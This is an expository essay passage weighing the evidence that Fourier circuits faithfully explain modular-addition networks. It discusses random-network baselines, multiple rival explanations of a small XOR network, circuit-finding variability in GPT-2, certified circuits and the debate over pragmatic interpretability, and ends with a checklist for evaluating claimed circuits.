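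### The argument for Fourier circuits

The case for the circuits comes down to four premises:

1. Trained networks have a structure that chance would not produce.
2. The circuits pass causal tests.
3. The account correctly predicts what researchers find in new networks.
4. Researchers have used the account to prove bounds on what networks do.

If all four were true without qualification, it would be hard to deny that the circuits are faithful explanations.

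**Chance.** *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper argues that interpretability methods often make the same kind of mistake, and recommends running the whole analysis on networks with random weights. With B random networks,

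P-value = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

In one of the paper's experiments, probes were trained to read the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of the language model BERT. The probes did better than guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model.

Fourier circuits should pass this test easily. An untrained embedding would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.05, far below the coefficients of Nanda and colleagues' trained networks. With 20 untrained networks for comparison, the P-value would be 1/21, or 0.048, the lowest possible with that many networks.

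Random weights are a weak baseline, though, because any kind of training might create structure. The paper also suggests comparing a network with its own partly trained checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues in effect did this with restricted loss, which was still high when the network had only memorised its training pairs. The first premise is the best supported of the four.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, draw on a philosophical account with three conditions for saying that an activation represents something. The activation must carry information about that thing, influence the model's behaviour in a way that fits the task, and be able to misrepresent it. The discrete Fourier transform provides evidence for the first condition, and ablation provides evidence for the second. To test the third, a researcher has to insert the wave for the wrong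 number and check whether the network gives the answer that would be right for that number.

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a test of this kind on GPT-J, but Nanda and colleagues did not run one on the toy network. The evidence on this point is therefore better for GPT-J, even though researchers understand its circuit less well than the toy network's. The ablations in toy networks also can't distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, since both need the key frequencies.

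*Evaluating Explanations* distinguishes fitting the data researchers had when they proposed an explanation from fitting data they collected later. The Fourier account has done fairly well on later data. It held for new random seeds and for multiplication, and the number of frequencies grew slowly with p, as predicted. But researchers did not anticipate the pizza algorithm, and the largest-margin theory wrongly implies that transformers use every frequency.

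Researchers absorbed these surprises by widening the account, which has a cost. The paper also asks that an explanation be hard to vary, meaning that small changes to it should make it worse. It defines this as a local maximum of

log(probability of the data given the explanation) − complexity of the explanation

The formula cos(w_k(a + b − c)) is hard to change without making it wrong. For example, changing the plus sign to a minus would make it give the right answer for only one pair in 113. The claim that a network "uses waves somehow" is consistent with almost any result, so confirmed predictions support it much less than they support the specific formulas.

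For modular addition, the published bounds cover only one ReLU layer in networks with constant attention, and they don't guarantee correct answers. Compact proofs have guaranteed high accuracy for some networks that combine permutations, but for fewer than half of those tested. *Evaluating Explanations* considers compact proofs promising, but one of its two authors, Louis Jaburi, also worked on the proofs for permutations.

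Even with a weak fourth premise, the argument makes it very likely that these networks add using a few waves that carry through to the logits. It is less conclusive about how a network combines the waves, and incompatible explanations of that step remain.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux and colleagues tested whether only one explanation meets the usual standards, using networks small enough to check every candidate. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR is addition modulo 2, so it is the smallest case of the task that Fourier circuits solve.

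The researchers first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them. Out of all the possible subnetworks, 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations. They found an average of 536 explanations per subnetwork, or 45,543 in total.

They then did the reverse, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. There are 56 ways to build XOR from AND, OR and NOT gates within the depth of this network. They tested two of them, and both passed every interchange intervention. Together, the two algorithms fitted the network in 159 ways, which differed in the neurons used or in the interpretation of their activations.

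When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

It is unclear how much of this applies to modular addition with a large p. An explanation of the XOR network has to match only four answers, each 0 or 1. The formula for Nanda and colleagues' network has five adjustable numbers and has to match more than 1.4 million logits, which should leave far fewer rival explanations that fit. The drop with additional gates also suggests this. But the transformer has 512 neurons, and the number of explanations grows with network size. Although researchers can run the network on every input, they can't check every circuit, because 512 neurons have about 10¹⁵⁴ subsets.

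Some differences between explanations are harmless. Frequencies k and p − k describe the same wave, and rotating the axes of a circle doesn't change the algorithm. Researchers have also found differences that matter. The coset and representation accounts described different mechanisms for the same kind of network, and a network can have clock-like logits without multiplying waves in its attention layer. In both cases, researchers made progress by examining the neurons more closely, which suggests that better tests can rule out some competing explanations.

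### Two paths to the same output

A small example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows why only some tests can distinguish between rival explanations. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, copy X, and the output Y is 1 if A or B is 1. Y therefore always equals X, and either node would be enough on its own.

There are four possible circuits: neither node, A alone, B alone, or both. We test a circuit by setting the nodes outside it to 0 and comparing the output with the network's. With neither node, Y is always 0, which is wrong whenever X is 1. The other three circuits always match the network's output, so we can't use this test to choose between them.

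Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates the circuit with both nodes, which correctly describes the network, and leaves a tie between A and B. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no other preference for simplicity can break the tie unless it treats them differently.

Setting one node at a time does settle the matter. A circuit ignores any change to a node outside it.

| Intervention | Network | A alone | B alone | Both |
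|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X (wrong) | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 (wrong) | X | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X (wrong) | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 (wrong) | X |

Only the circuit with both nodes is right in every row, and the two interventions on A would have been enough to identify it.

*Evaluating Explanations* uses a looser definition of minimality than being the smallest circuit. The circuit with both A and B passes, because removing B matters once A is gone. The circuit with only A fails the completeness test, because removing A breaks the circuit but not the network. Together, the two tests are enough to identify the right circuit, but only because the completeness test includes removing single nodes from the network.

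Key frequencies can be redundant in the same way, because either of two waves may be enough to rank the correct answer first. The earlier swap between 9 + 7 and 12 + 8 would show which frequencies a network uses. The network would answer 3 if it used only frequency 1, 7 if it used only frequency 5, and 2 only if it used both.

Adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that pass them all, but in large networks nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate rival explanations. Swaps can also mislead if a researcher searches too freely for where an algorithm might be. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, such searches have found algorithms even in random networks. Fourier analysis limits this search because the DFT fixes the directions before the test.

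### How much the analyst's choices matter

Two researchers can also reach different conclusions by setting up the same method differently. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured this for a common way of finding circuits in language models. The EU's AI Act motivated the study because it requires companies to document how high-risk systems work, and a circuit would be poor documentation if a second analyst would have found a different one.

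Mahale studied GPT-2 small on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. The study varied seven analysis choices, such as how to remove a component and how to score the result, using only settings from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were most important and how many components it involved.

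Two randomly chosen analyses reached different conclusions 73.2% of the time. The most common conclusion (41%) was that the behaviour is located in many components, mostly in early layers. The next most common (28%) was that it is located in a few components in late layers. Requiring everyone to use the same score reduced disagreement only to 59.4%.

Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When the statement named only the layers and Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, disagreement fell to 27.1%. Disagreement was 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes, so the method finds some real structure. The study covers one model and one task, and a single scoring method accounts for about half of the circuits that survived.

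The problem remains even in a network with only 12,769 inputs. Researchers can run every input instead of choosing a sample, but they still have to choose the score, the method of removal and the cut-off. In Mahale's study, the choice of sample and wording mattered least. Fixing the sample reduced disagreement by 0.1 percentage points and fixing the wording by 0.8, while fixing the score reduced it by 13.8. The remaining choices have already changed conclusions about toy networks. For example, Sager and colleagues' always-active neurons looked important when they were removed but not when they were replaced with their averages. Nobody seems to have run such a grid of analyses on a Fourier circuit, although it would take little compute.

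Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a partial remedy in *Certified Circuits*. They run a circuit-finding method on 1,000 random subsets of the examples. They keep a component if nearly all runs include it and drop it if nearly all runs exclude it. If the runs are more divided, they treat the component as undecided and leave it out of the circuit.

The result comes with a guarantee, at 99.9% confidence, that these decisions would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples. If each subset omits an example with probability d, and a decision needs agreement in more than a share τ of runs, then

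r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln d, rounded down.

With their usual settings for images, d = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. On three tasks with GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with 38% to 75% fewer connections.

This guarantee adds nothing when researchers can test a network on every pair, because there is no sample to change. It also doesn't cover the choice of score or removal method. A stable circuit may still be the wrong one. In the two-path example, a method that always chose A would be perfectly stable.

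The accuracy figures for images need care too. On a set of especially difficult photographs, the full network got 7% right and the certified circuits got 94%, so the circuits weren't reproducing what the network does. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of the class it was meant to recognise, so a circuit that always named that class would score 100%.

### Known mathematics and manual work

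Another objection is that Fourier circuits exist but finding them doesn't prove much. Modular addition has an exact formula and a well-known transform, so researchers had a good idea of what to look for. Even so, the analysis took a lot of manual work.

The best evidence for this objection is multiplication, where researchers using the ordinary DFT missed the waves that Nguyen later found. If researchers can miss such a simple structure by choosing the wrong transform, they are likely to miss much more in tasks for which nobody knows the right one.

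The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that findings from toy models may not apply to large networks, that reverse-engineering requires careful analysis by a specialist, and that explanations may reflect a story people have imposed on the network. Another review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), adds that most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces a single token. Behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains difficult to explain, and studying networks that output one number doesn't help.

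Parts of this objection have good replies. Knowing the mathematics of a task doesn't reveal which algorithm a network uses. Two teams who knew the long-established theory of permutation groups still proposed different mechanisms. Nobody seems to have predicted the pizza algorithm or its correction at twice the frequency. Known mathematics also makes rival formulas easier to test.

Most of the manual work is in the first analysis. Once researchers know what to measure, a program can repeat the measurements on hundreds of networks. *Unboxing the Black Box* suggests that sharing knowledge between models could save a lot of work if different models learn similar structures. Fourier circuits only partly support this, because the frequencies and the role of attention vary between networks.

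Millière and Buckner call research on toy models painstaking, but they also use modular addition as evidence in a larger debate, in which some sceptics compare language models to giant tables of memorised answers. The modular addition network first memorised answers and then learned a general rule. This shows that transformers can learn such rules, though not that any particular language model has done so.

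The objection is therefore a weak argument against the circuits as explanations of the small networks, but a much stronger one against taking them as a sign that researchers will soon understand large models equally well.

### Ambitious and pragmatic aims

Neel Nanda, who worked out the modular addition algorithm and now leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, no longer aims for this kind of complete explanation. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains why the team moved from reverse-engineering to work that it can check on current models. One of his examples is Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested. In that research, simple steering, which changes a model's activations directly, worked better than more complex methods.

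Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends judging research by proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a safety goal. It recommends that researchers start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, and develop new ones only if those fail. The forum post *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as saying that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". In the podcaster Rob Wiblin's summary, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

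A blog post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that this way of scoring research will crowd out understanding. Interpretability methods take a lot of resources, and under the pragmatic approach they have to compete with methods that treat the model as a black box and don't need those resources. Work that scores well will survive, whether or not anybody learned how the model works. The post argues that researchers should commit to one aim or the other.

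Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach allows exploratory projects if they have a time limit and end with a proxy task as a check. But the original work on modular addition might have been hard to justify under that rule, since its main result was an algorithm for a problem that nobody needs a neural network to solve. It is reasonable to worry that the pragmatic approach will crowd out this kind of research, where any practical benefit comes much later.

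The debate affects which standard to use for judging an explanation, but neither side's position depends on whether Fourier circuits are faithful. Nanda changed his mind about what is feasible and useful in large models, and he has not withdrawn the earlier result. Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation only has to help people predict and control a network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic view, but warns that a method can seem useful by chance, so even a test of usefulness needs a random network for comparison.

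For toy networks, it is worth trying to rule out all but one mechanism, because these networks are mainly used to test whether interpretability methods find the right one. They can't serve that purpose if several incompatible mechanisms remain possible.

### A checklist for a claimed Fourier circuit

1. Check that the network answers unseen pairs correctly, including pairs whose mirror images are also unseen.
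2. Check that the researchers chose the transform from the algebra of the task, or ran the same search on untrained networks.
3. Follow each frequency from the embeddings to the logits. A peak in W_E alone is not enough.
4. Look for the fit of rival formulas, such as the clock and the pizza, and for the fit in each direction separately.
5. See what happens to the loss, as well as the accuracy, when the researchers remove each frequency and then all of them. The result should hold whether they use zeros, averages or activations from other inputs.
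6. Look for a swap in which the algorithm predicts a particular wrong answer.
7. Compare the simplified network with the original pair by pair. A lower loss is a mismatch too.
8. Ask how many random seeds and training settings gave the same result, and how many networks the researchers excluded.
9. Match the claim to the evidence. Waves in the logits support a claim about the output, while a claim about how the network combines a and b needs evidence from attention and the neurons.
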